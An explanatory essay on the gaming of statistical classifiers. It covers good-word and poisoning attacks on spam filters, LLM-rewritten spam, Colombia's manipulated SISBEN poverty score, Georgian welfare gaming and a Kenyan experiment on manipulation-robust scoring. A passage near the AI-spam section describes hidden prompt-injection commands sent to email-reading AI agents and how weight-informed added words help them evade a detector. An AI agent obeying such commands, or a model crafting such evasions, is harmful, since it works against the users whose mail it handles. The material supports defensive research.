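Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a message contains three words that are 20, 10 and 5 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds that it is spam are 1,000 to 1, and the filter blocks anything above 100 to 1. The spammer adds innocent words, each twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each one halves the odds, to 500, 250, 125 and then 62.5 to 1, so the fourth word gets the message delivered. If the operator lowers the threshold to 50 to 1, the spammer needs only one more word. The filter now also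 blocks legitimate messages that score between 50 and 100 to 1, because their senders don't know to add innocent words.

Researchers call this a good-word attack. Paul Graham, the programmer who did most to popularise these filters, was not worried at first. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he reported that spammers were already trying to add innocent words and remove suspicious ones, but that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. He had argued a year earlier that the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of her job. These differ for each recipient, and a spammer had no way to find them.

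In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks he tried in 2004 on POPFile, a filter that learns from one user's mail. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the modified copies got through. He then added a hidden remote image that reported back whenever a copy arrived, and used the reports to learn which words helped. This worked, but it took 10,000 messages to a single user, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it.

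### How many words a spammer needs

A large provider's filter is easier to attack if it applies the same word scores to everyone, because a list of words that gets spam past the filter on one account then works on every account. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied this case with 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word scores, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its scores to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both had a false reject rate of 10%. Lowd and Meek then calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

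| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares public texts with known spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Tests words until enough of them work | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Tests words to find the strongest | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, apparently because spammers had already used so many of them. Adding words that are common in news articles but rare in spam helped messages get past the filter, even without feedback from it. With feedback, spammers could use much shorter word lists, but they had to send test messages to get it. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who then gets 10 million through, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only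 1,000 accounts.

Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer false accepts than naive Bayes. But it was easier to game for a spammer who could test words, because it gave some words very large scores. An operator who chose between the two on ordinary test results would have picked the filter that was easier to game. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller scores, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

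### Retraining and anticipating

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. They let a simulated spammer add up to 100 words per message from a tested list of 1,000. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% or 87% less spam than before, depending on the list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 recent messages that included the altered spam, both blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack.

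This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The spammer kept using the same word list after the filter had learned it, and the operator knew which of the altered messages were spam. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Labelling messages also costs money. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, a paper on blog spam, partly addresses this with a method that uses a group of classifiers to detect when performance may be slipping, then retrains without anyone labelling new examples.

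The alternative is to anticipate the attack. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents a filter that assumes spammers make whatever changes get a message past ordinary naive Bayes with the least effort. When a message looks innocent, the filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into it and how common those originals are. If they are common enough, it blocks the message. A score just below the old threshold, in a message padded with very innocent words, is therefore enough to raise suspicion.

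The test used mail from a linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Ordinary naive Bayes let through 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, naive Bayes let through all 481, while a filter that anticipated the changes let through 93. Synonym swaps were harder to counter. Naive Bayes let through 408 of those messages, and the anticipating filter let through 164. In the added-words test, the anticipating filter also reduced false rejects from two to none, because a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate once all spammers use disguises.

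The method required exact information about the spammer's costs and options, and it assumed the spammer didn't know the filter was designed to anticipate changes. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels without settling. The filter came to treat words that spammers overused as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. Those words then stopped counting as signs of spam, and spammers started using them again.

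### Contaminating the mail a filter learns from

Frequent retraining gives senders a second route, because they send some of the mail that the filter learns from. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested this on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. The operator correctly labelled their attack messages as spam, but each contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, so the retrained filter associated those words with spam.

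With 10,000 training messages, about 100 attack messages (1%) were enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues describe the effect on spam as marginal, so the attack raised false rejects but left false accepts almost unchanged. A spammer benefits only indirectly, if users get so tired of searching for lost mail that they switch the filter off.

Other attackers may want to cause false rejects. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends a customer spam containing rivals' names and products to stop the customer from receiving the rivals' bids. In their tests, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in each targeted message changed the filter's verdict on 60% of those messages.

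The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When attack messages made up 2% of the training mail, the most effective realistic version contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would probably have weakened the attack, although Nelson and colleagues think attackers could adapt.

A more general defence trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards messages that do too much damage. It caught every mass attack message and discarded no ordinary spam. It failed against attacks on a single future message, because the damage doesn't appear until that message arrives. A second defence adjusts the thresholds automatically. It kept all legitimate mail out of the spam category, but nearly all spam ended up in a middle category, "unsure", which users would have to sort themselves.

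Contamination can raise false accepts too, though Graham-Cumming's one test suggests that this takes a very large amount of mail. He flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one meaningless word. The filter retrained on its own verdicts, so the flood increased its count of spam messages, and every truly suspicious word then appeared in a smaller share of them. The false accept rate rose from 0.2% to about 3%, or 101 of 3,417 spam messages. This required 341,700 extra messages, nearly 3,400 for each spam message delivered. An operator can prevent the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's memory. Systems that update a person's biometric template face a more gradual version of this problem.

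### Which tricks died out and which persisted

Archives of old spam show which tricks senders used. Most long-term studies rely on SpamAssassin, a free filter that combines a learned word score with hundreds of handwritten tests, each for one trait of spam. Researchers can run these tests on mail from different years to see when each trait appears and disappears.

In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied 495 tests for spam traits. According to their counts, as repeated in *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008), 236 traits had died out or nearly died out, 64 persisted, and 195 followed no simple pattern. Irwin and Friedman also examined their own collection of 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007, and classed 51% of traits as extinct and 31% as persistent. Both studies found that about half of the traits disappear, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because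 Pu and Webb had not published their definitions and Irwin and Friedman had to create their own. Irwin and Friedman's "extinct" group also includes traits that were hardly ever present.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran the text and header tests from six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. For every release except the newest, the new tests matched less and less spam after the release date. The 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007.

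| Trait | Year SpamAssassin added the test | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name suggests a temporary address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer gives a row of numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

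The traits that died out were mostly easy to fix, such as a wrong date or a subject line in capitals. Five of the ten persistent traits that Calais Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one. A spammer who sends through hijacked home computers may find these traits harder to change than a subject line.

It is less clear how much of the decline the filters caused. Developers write tests for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak is likely to decline anyway. Calais Guerra and colleagues credit SpamAssassin's 2004 release with driving out a way of hiding words in a message's formatting code, but they also report that its use had started to fall at the end of 2003. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason, 2005) argues that some very successful tests keep working long after spammers can read them, citing one that matched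 17% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail.

The same data give a rough idea of how false accepts grow when a filter isn't updated. Calais Guerra and colleagues sort the messages into four groups and give each release's detection rate for each group. Weighted by group size, these rates imply that the 2004 release would have missed about 65% of the whole archive and the 2009 release about 13%. Both figures overstate what a working filter would miss, because the researchers had switched off SpamAssassin's lists of known bad senders.

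In 2010 the newest filter release was the best match for only 60% of spam. Older releases were better for the rest, presumably because some senders still used old software. Deleting tests that seem out of date is therefore risky. One group of messages was common before 2002, and no release in the study caught more than a third of it. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that earlier filters had detected these messages well and that developers dropped the tests once the messages became rare. By 2010 the group was growing slightly again.

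### User reports and sender reputation

Email operators have an advantage over a benefits agency because the people who receive their false accepts can report them. The Hotmail labels that Lowd and Meek used came from volunteers who marked some of their messages as spam or legitimate. False rejects are harder to see because, as Nelson and colleagues note, people rarely look in the spam folder. An operator who learns only from complaints about the inbox will therefore tend to make the filter too strict.

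The reports are also unreliable because users press the wrong button, disagree about what counts as spam, and sometimes mislabel mail on purpose. Lowd and Meek thought these errors made their filters' raw error rates meaningless, so they published only comparisons.

User reports become more useful when the operator also uses them to track each sender's reputation. If many users report mail from one internet address or domain, the filter can treat the next message from there with suspicion, whatever its text. A spammer can rewrite a message in seconds, but to get a good reputation he must spend some time sending mail that people want, or take over a computer or account that already has one. In the terms of the standard model, manipulation is harder for him and he can do less of it.

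Nick Feamster said in a Georgia Tech announcement that spammers can change their content more easily than engineers can build filters for it. *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, by Ramachandran and Feamster, provided the evidence by tracing over 10 million spam messages during 18 months to the networks that sent them. Spammers have a harder time changing the networks they send from, but they can still get addresses with no bad record by using networks of hijacked computers.

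Large providers now rely explicitly on sender reputation. In February 2024, Google began requiring anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to keep users' spam reports below 0.3% and to authenticate their messages, which lets Gmail verify the domain they come from. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in May 2025. Authentication stops spammers from using another domain's reputation and makes spam reports count against the right sender, though spammers can still authenticate their own domains.

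### Spam written by language models

Language models have made rewriting even easier. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study by the email security company and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They calibrated detectors of machine-written text on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when people wrote nearly all emails. By April 2025, the detectors classified 51% of spam as machine-written, but only 14% of the more targeted emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

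Some of the spam emails were reworded versions of a single message, and Barracuda thinks that senders were testing which wording got past filters and attracted clicks. The study provides little evidence of how often they succeeded, because its data are emails that Barracuda had detected. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, is not very worried about machine-written spam as long as it remains text (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

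A laboratory test helps explain why he may be right. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rephrase spam that SpamAssassin had caught, at a cost of 0.17 cents per message. When the rewritten messages kept their original headers, the technical lines that record details such as a message's route, 9.4% passed. That rose to 73.7% when Josten and Weis removed most of the headers. Replacing suspicious words one at a time from a list got at most 0.4% through.

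The 73.7% figure comes from only 137 messages, because without headers SpamAssassin had already missed 91% of the spam before any rewriting. Across all the spam tested, rewriting raised the false accept rate from 91% to 96% without full headers, and from 38% to 43% with them. Removing the headers raised the rate far more than rewriting did. The spam was about 20 years old and SpamAssassin ran on its default settings, so these rates don't describe a modern provider's filter. GPT-3.5 refused about a fifth of the requests and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%, though a spammer can look for a more compliant model.

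Personalized messages may be a bigger change than better prose. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which software searched the web for each of 7,700 participants' email addresses and wrote to them individually. Nearly three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing (fraudulent mail that tries to trick the reader into a harmful action). The experiment did not test whether filters would have stopped the messages. But it weakens Graham's old argument, because a program can now find some of the names and work vocabulary that he expected spammers never to know.

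Operators can also use language models as filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on a collection that includes 19,800 synthetic variants of real emails. Both detected phishing well but had trouble telling spam from legitimate mail. That problem may not be fully solvable, because the same advertisement can be spam to one person and welcome to another. The models' performance also depended on whether they saw metadata such as the sender.

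The good-word attack has reappeared now that some people let AI agents read and answer their email. Attackers send these agents messages with hidden commands. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tested a detector for such messages that adds up weighted features, much as the filters of 2004 did. Adding words chosen with knowledge of the detector's weights helped the attacker, but adding random innocent text didn't.

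The same paper measured how much signals outside the text help. The researchers took 500 attacks and replaced three phrases that were specific to their test collection. A detector that used only text and fixed rules missed 17.6% of the attacks before the change and 44.6% after it. A detector that also compared the user's request with what the agent was about to do missed 7.2% before and 8.4% after.

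## Colombia's poverty score: eligibility after officials learned the formula

In the mid-1990s Colombia began using a points formula to choose the beneficiaries of its social programmes. The formula was called SISBEN, a Spanish acronym for "system for identifying potential beneficiaries". The local officials who ran SISBEN were the people best placed to game it, unlike spammers, who attack a filter from outside.

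### From interview to score

Municipal staff went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked each family roughly 24 questions about schooling, housing, income, water and waste. A computer program from the central government converted the answers into points and added them into a score from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the best off. City families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance, the score's main use until 2002.

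Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, traced how the gaming of this score changed over time. Their 2010 working paper of the same name uses the records of about 18 million city dwellers from 1994 to 2003. The weights in Camacho and Conover's web appendix show how little could separate acceptance from refusal, as in this invented family:

| Part of the score | Answers | Points |
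|---|---|---|
| Education | Main earner finished primary school, members over 11 average four to five years of schooling, no social security | 6.44 |
| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, a few basic appliances | 17.35 |
| Household | Some children, half the members work, one room for every two people, income per head 0.4 times the minimum wage | 7.00 |
| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to a sewer, rubbish collection | 17.36 |
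| Total | | 48.15 |

The family misses the threshold by 1.15 points. If the form listed the family's income per person as 0.3 times the minimum wage instead of 0.4, the score would drop to 46.80 and the family would qualify.

### Elections first, then the formula

In the early years, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. Municipalities chose when to hold interviews, and the number of interviews rose around local elections, most noticeably before the 1997 mayoral election. Camacho and Conover call this timing strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

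Sometime after July 1997, the National Planning Department, which had designed the score, gave municipal administrators the exact formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. People were also learning that they needed a low score as well as an interview. In 1998, the distribution of scores broke sharply at the eligibility threshold of 47, with far more people just below it than just above. Camacho and Conover put the break at no more than 0.08 in each year from 1994 to 1997, 0.87 in 1998, a peak of 1.68 in 2001 and 1.55 in 2003. These figures are apparently in percentage points of that year's interviewees per point of score. Meanwhile, the surges in interviews before elections had faded.

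Camacho and Conover explain the switch with a model of a mayor who can win votes in two ways. He can hold a share $n$ of all interviews before the election, or he can lower the scores of a share $p$ of the people above the threshold. If the costs of the two methods rise with the squares of $n$ and $p$, at rates $\eta$ and $c$, his best mix is

$$\frac{p}{n}=\frac{\eta}{c}\cdot\frac{1-F}{F},$$

where $F$ is the share of people who truly qualify. In Colombia that was about half, so the mix depended almost entirely on which method was cheaper. The pamphlet reduced $c$, because officials no longer had to guess which answers to change.

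The model also predicts more cheating where elections are close, and the data offer some support. When the winner's margin in the previous mayoral race was 18 percentage points narrower, the break in the six months before the next election was larger by about 15% of its average size. This estimate rests on only 132 observations. The link disappeared in interviews from the preceding six months, as expected if mayors were seeking votes. In the same months a year earlier, the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant, but too imprecise to rule out a similar effect. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or run for another office.

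### How the bunching test works

Looking for a break like the one at 47 is called a bunching test. The government picked the threshold, and families with true scores on either side of it, such as 46 and 48, live in much the same way. Without gaming, the number of families at each score should therefore change gradually across the threshold.

The analyst first checks that the formula doesn't produce a pile-up by itself. SISBEN allowed about 16 billion combinations of answers, and Camacho and Conover found no jump at 47 when they counted how many combinations led to each score. The analyst then fits one curve to the scores below the threshold and another to those above it, and extends both to the threshold. If the curves are at clearly different heights there, someone has probably moved cases across it. To estimate how many, the analyst draws a smooth curve through the scores further away,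 then counts how many real cases exceed that curve on the eligible side and how many are missing on the other.

Suppose there are 1,000 families at every whole score from 43 to 52, and officials subtract five points from 30% of the families at each score from 48 to 52. That leaves 1,300 families at each score from 43 to 47 and 700 at each score from 48 to 52. The surplus at the lower scores is 1,500, which equals the number of false accepts.

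If officials gave those 1,500 families a score of 31 instead, no surplus would appear just below the threshold, and the break at 47 would halve from 600 to 300. If the families' original scores had also been in the 60s, no break would appear. The test can therefore miss cheating that puts scores well below the threshold. In one Colombian municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31.

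### Altered answers or real poverty

A break doesn't prove that anyone lied. Colombia's 1999 recession, when the economy shrank by 4.2%, may have made more people eligible, but it should have lowered the whole distribution without creating a break at 47. Camacho and Conover applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to look poor, and found no break in any of them. The official scores for 1994 closely resembled the 1993 survey scores, but by 2003 the official scores were far lower than that year's survey scores.

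Two findings count against another possible explanation, that officials became better at finding the poor. Apart from the election peaks, the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady. Camacho and Conover also examined one municipality with a sharp break after 1998. According to the 1993 census, the blocks where officials held interviews after 1998 were no poorer than those they had visited earlier.

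When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, and the recalculated scores had the same break. So in most places, whoever cheated had changed the answers and let the program compute the total. Four municipalities instead recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, all below the threshold.

Camacho and Conover then searched for families whose four component scores all matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. In the places where this was most common, they flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of those in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

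Camacho and Conover's estimate of the total is much larger and rougher. They calculate that about three million people had altered scores between 1994 and 2003, a third as many as should have qualified, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. The flagged records make up only about 14% of those three million. If half of the 18 million people in the data truly scored above 47, the false accept rate among them was about one in three. That is an average over the decade, and most of the cheating came late. They also concede that some people with lowered scores may have been truly in need, in which case the officials were correcting false rejects.

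The gaming also affected research. Miller (2013) and two co-authors considered the official scores too unreliable for studying how the insurance affected the poor, so they built their own scores from independent surveys.

### Officials who cheat for applicants

In the standard model, the person who makes the effort to manipulate the classifier is the one who wants to be accepted. In Colombia, an official could change the answers of thousands of families, possibly without their knowledge, with little effort per family and benefit by gaining votes.

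Some families did cheat on their own, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid belongings or borrowed children for the interview. But interviewers could see the walls and floor, and families had to show identity papers. The 45,000 people who scored 31 shared a supervisor, a coordinator and a data-entry clerk, which is hard to explain if each family lied separately.

Officials could also change many scores at once by entering the wrong minimum wage. The program asked the clerk to type in the year's figure, and one that was too high made every family's income look smaller. In 720 municipalities, Camacho and Conover found income points that didn't match the answers, which a wrong minimum wage would explain. They can't tell whether the errors were deliberate. Clerks who forgot to update the wage would have made families look richer, not poorer.

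A limit on applications per family would have done little against this kind of gaming. Examining scores nationally might have helped, but the planning department had no combined file in which to look for a break in the scores. Each municipality kept its own database, according to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy document from CONPES, Colombia's economic and social policy council.

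### Households that ask for a second interview in Georgia

In the country of Georgia, households themselves seem to have gamed the score. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied a cash benefit that has used a similar poverty score since 2015. Under the 2019 rates, a family of two adults and two children lost 120 lari a month, about \$42, if its score was just over 65,000 instead of just under. The average household income in the study was 288 lari.

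A household that disagreed with its score could request another interview after a year, so McConnell and Millán-Quijano could compare first and final scores. The distribution of first scores was smooth at the 65,000 threshold, but final scores bunched just below it. About 10% of households just under the threshold requested another interview, compared with about 30% just over it. The rate of interviews initiated by the agency did not jump at the threshold. Scores also did not bunch at two lower thresholds, where the benefit fell by only 10 lari per person.

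Households that requested a second interview reported less livestock than before, relative to households the agency chose to reassess. Their reports of land and building quality showed no such change, presumably because livestock is easier to move. McConnell and Millán-Quijano can't tell whether people hid the animals or sold them. The researchers did not know the formula's weights, and a household wouldn't need to know them either, as long as it guessed that livestock counted.

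They treat a request for a second interview as attempted manipulation, which is probably too broad. Families whose first score was wrongly high also have the most reason to ask for another interview if they landed just above the threshold of 65,000. Even if everyone answered honestly, random differences between interviews would move some of these families below the threshold, while families already below it had less reason to try again. The bunching is therefore probably a mix of cheating, lucky retries and corrected false rejects.

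About 45% of the requests brought a higher benefit without a sanction. McConnell and Millán-Quijano put the cost at about 109,000 lari a month, or 25% of the initial payments to households with scores between 65,000 and 70,000. That share is large, but only of the benefits paid to this narrow group, and it involved about 400 households. Officials in Colombia worked on a far larger scale.

The Georgian data also provide a rare check on the bunching test. Two versions of the test estimated that 13.3% and 11.4% of households were missing from just above the threshold. The direct estimate, based on households that requested an interview and ended up with a higher benefit, was 11.7%. The test seems to work well when scores change only slightly.

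McConnell and Millán-Quijano would keep second interviews so that poor families can correct errors, and would replace the large drop in benefits with smaller steps. In the standard model, smaller steps reduce the gain from crossing any one threshold, so people will do less to cross it. Honorati and Carraro later re-estimated Georgia's formula for the World Bank and discussed moving towards a means test, which checks income more directly.

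### Secrecy and redesign in Colombia

Colombia introduced a second version of SISBEN between 2002 and 2005. The planning department kept the new formula secret, built a national database and restricted interviews during election campaigns. It also dropped income per head, which was easy to fake, and gave the most weight to the official class of the family's housing, known as its stratum.

A 2010 policy note from Universidad de los Andes judged this version more robust but reported signs that people were manipulating the stratum. According to CONPES, people asked interviewers to record a lower one, and no control stopped them. They could guess that a poorer address would help without knowing the exact formula. Secrecy may still have made cheating harder for officials, but the government changed so much at once that nobody can isolate the effect of secrecy. A field experiment in Kenya has since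 directly measured the harm from disclosing a rule.

The third version, in use from November 2011, dropped the stratum, but municipalities could calculate a provisional score before the planning department published the official one. This let local staff and residents find out which changes lowered a score, much as a spammer learns from test messages. By the end of 2015, the number of people with scores below 30, low enough for nearly all national programmes, had grown by 13% a year, compared with 4.4% for the whole database. One type of housing accounted for at most 7% of homes in surveys but between 24% and 43% in SISBEN, depending on the area. One family that had lived in a house reported living in a single room, and its score fell from 12 to 5.1 although nothing else had changed.

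The score also became less accurate through natural drift. CONPES applied the formula to independent survey answers, which SISBEN applicants could not have gamed, and still found that its errors had grown by 2015. By its measure of income poverty, errors of inclusion (non-poor people with scores below 50) rose from 46.8% to 49.9%, and errors of exclusion rose from 19.8% to 28.5%. The weights came from the 2005 census and had gone out of date. Using census data did keep gamed SISBEN answers out of the formula, whereas refitting it on the planning department's own records might have let them in.

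In 2016, 74% of the people in the database still had information from 2009 to 2011, partly because they feared losing their benefits if they reported a job or a new appliance. A family whose circumstances improved could therefore become a false accept by not updating its record.

Universidad de los Andes considers regular renewal of the index the most important defence, because it stops people from learning how to distort it. The law required a review every three years, but the government approved the fourth version only in December 2016, five years after the third came into use. In *Aprobada reforma al Sisbén para hacer justicia social* (2016), the planning department (DNP) promised to punish cheats. The new version estimates a household's capacity to earn. According to Cali's city government (Alcaldía de Cali), it sorts people into four groups, from A (extremely poor) to D (non-poor). The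 plan also called for more checks against other government records.

Stricter checks can also exclude honest people. El Cronista's *Es oficial* reports that people with inconsistent or outdated records risk losing their benefits. Fundación Karisma's *Datos y dignidad*, a guide to the fair use of data in social protection, argues that the current design restricts access to the survey and makes it almost impossible for people to correct their data.

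## A field experiment in Kenya: measuring what it costs to game a score

An experiment can isolate the effect of secrecy, which Colombia's reforms couldn't do, by disclosing a rule to randomly chosen people and hiding it from the rest. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran such an experiment in Nairobi in 2019 and January 2020, and report it in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They also estimated the manipulation costs of more than 60 behaviours and used them to build a rule that accounts for gaming in advance. The paper is in *Forthcoming Articles*, the American Economic Review's list of accepted papers. A 2020 version had a stronger title, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

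The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app analyses how people use their phones to decide whether to lend them small sums. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers were learning which behaviour raised their credit limits. Björkegren and colleagues cite a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

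### How the app paid people

The researchers recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners through the Busara Center, which runs behavioural studies in Nairobi. An app on each phone recorded over 1,000 measures of use, such as how many calls the owner made and which apps she opened. Every Wednesday the app offered her a new challenge, and a week later she received her earnings by mobile money. One Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.

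In control weeks, participants received a flat payment however they used their phones. The data from these weeks show how people behave when they have no reason to pretend.

In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 cents for each text sent in the evening. The researchers drew the behaviour and the rate at random, so differences in response couldn't be due to who got which offer. A few rates were negative, so each action reduced the participant's pay. The weekly earnings limit rose from $2.50 to $10 in October 2019. For comparison, a typical digital loan in Kenya was about $4.80.

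In the last eight weeks, the researchers tested complete rules. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid people for resembling a certain type of person. In one challenge, participants could earn up to $10 if the app classified them as high earners. Other targets included scoring high on an intelligence test, being married and having advanced technical skills. The payment rose smoothly with the score, with no threshold for winning.

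In this stage, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026, online appendix dated August) randomised the target, whether a standard or a robust rule set the payment, and whether the participant could see that rule. If the rule was disclosed, participants saw a formula in plain words, with terms such as 5 cents for every 10 calls, and sliders for trying out different amounts. Participants with a hidden rule knew only the target and the top reward. Once participants had seen a disclosed rule for a target, they never got a hidden rule for that target.

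Participants had to opt in before they saw their challenge, so they couldn't skip unattractive challenges at that point. They could still fail to upload their data afterwards, and the analysis leaves out any week without an upload.

### From manipulation costs to a robust rule

Suppose a rule pays $a + w^\top x'$, where $x'$ lists the behaviours a user shows, $w$ lists the weights and $a$ is the base payment. Her natural behaviour is $x$. If she departs from it, she bears a quadratic cost, so she chooses $x'$ to maximise

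$$a + w^\top x' - \tfrac12 (x'-x)^\top C_i\,(x'-x).$$

The matrix $C_i$ holds her manipulation costs. She keeps changing her behaviour until a little more of it costs as much as it earns, which happens when $C_i(x'-x) = w$. Her behaviour is then

$$x' = x + C_i^{-1} w.$$

If faking one behaviour doesn't affect the cost of faking another, behaviour $j$ shifts by $w_j/c_j$. Suppose each text pays a user 1 cent ($w_j = 1$) and $c_j$ is 0.035. She sends about 29 extra texts. The cost of each extra text rises from almost nothing for the first to almost a cent for the last. Together they cost her about 14 cents, half of what they earn her.

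Unlike in the standard model, every extra point pays here, so everyone moves, and how far they move doesn't depend on where they started.

A standard rule takes the weights that best predict each person's correct payment $y$ from natural behaviour $x$. The robust rule takes the weights that best predict it from the behaviour those same weights will produce:

$$(a,w)_{\text{robust}} = \arg\min_{a,w}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - a - w^\top(x + C_i^{-1}w)\right)^2\right].$$

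Gaming makes the rule less accurate because some people are better at it than others, so a skilled gamer looks the same as someone who deserves a high payment. If everyone found gaming equally hard, it would only waste effort. Everyone's score would rise by the same amount, and the operator could subtract that amount from the base payment, much as raising a threshold as far as users can raise their scores restores the original error rates. The operator doesn't know who the skilled gamers are when the rule is in use, so the estimator averages over the range of abilities found in the experiment.

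### When the better predictor is cheaper to fake

Suppose the correct payment is $10 + 3x_1 + 2x_2$ dollars, where $x_1$ is a person's number of texts and $x_2$ is their number of calls. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and they are unrelated to each other. Texts are the better predictor but are easier to fake: the cost $c_j$ is 1 for texts and 8 for calls. Half the people game the score as the model predicts, and the other half never do.

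The standard rule puts a weight of 3 on texts and 2 on calls, and it pays everyone correctly until people change their behavior in response. The gamers then add 3 standard deviations of texts and 0.25 of calls, which raises their pay by 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.25 = $9.50. Cutting the base payment by the average overpayment of $4.75 leaves gamers overpaid by $4.75 and everyone else underpaid by the same amount.

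The robust weights are 1.39 for texts and 1.75 for calls, with a base payment of $8.84. Calls now count for more than texts, although texts are the better predictor in ungamed data. In this example, each robust weight is

$$w_j = \frac{b_j}{1 + s/c_j},$$

where $b_j$ is the standard weight and $s$ is about 1.16 for both features. The smaller the cost of faking a feature, the more its weight shrinks. If everyone gamed equally, $s$ would be zero and the weights wouldn't shrink at all.

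| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Typical error, no gaming | Typical error, half game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 2 | $0 | $6.72 |
| Standard, base payment cut by $4.75 | 3 | 2 | $4.75 | $4.75 |
| LASSO, mild penalty | 2 | 1 | $1.41 | $3.24 |
| LASSO, strong penalty | 1 | 0 | $2.83 | $2.92 |
| Calls only | 0 | 2 | $3.00 | $3.02 |
| Robust | 1.39 | 1.75 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The typical error here is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the actual payment and the correct one.

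Björkegren and colleagues fitted their standard rules with LASSO, a common method for producing short rules. It adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$ to the squared error, which pulls weights towards zero and removes the weakest features. But the penalty doesn't depend on manipulation costs. In this example it reduces both weights by the same amount, so calls drop out first, leaving only the feature that is easy to fake. Even the best possible penalty leaves a typical error of $2.66. The operator also couldn't find that penalty by testing on ungamed data, where any shrinkage makes the rule less accurate.

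The robust rule does better than dropping texts altogether because half the people still don't fake theirs. Some operators would drop texts because they are easy to fake.

Retraining gave mixed results in the researchers' simulation with three features. The standard rule's squared error rose from 0.25 to about 4,200 once people responded to it. An operator who refitted the rule to only the latest data each round was still alternating between two bad rules after 1,000 rounds. Refitting to all the data collected so far, including data from before anyone gamed, reduced the error to 10.1 by the third rule and eventually to 7.2, nearly as low as the robust rule's 6.9. This works only if the operator can tolerate the errors of the first two rounds and learn the correct answers afterwards.

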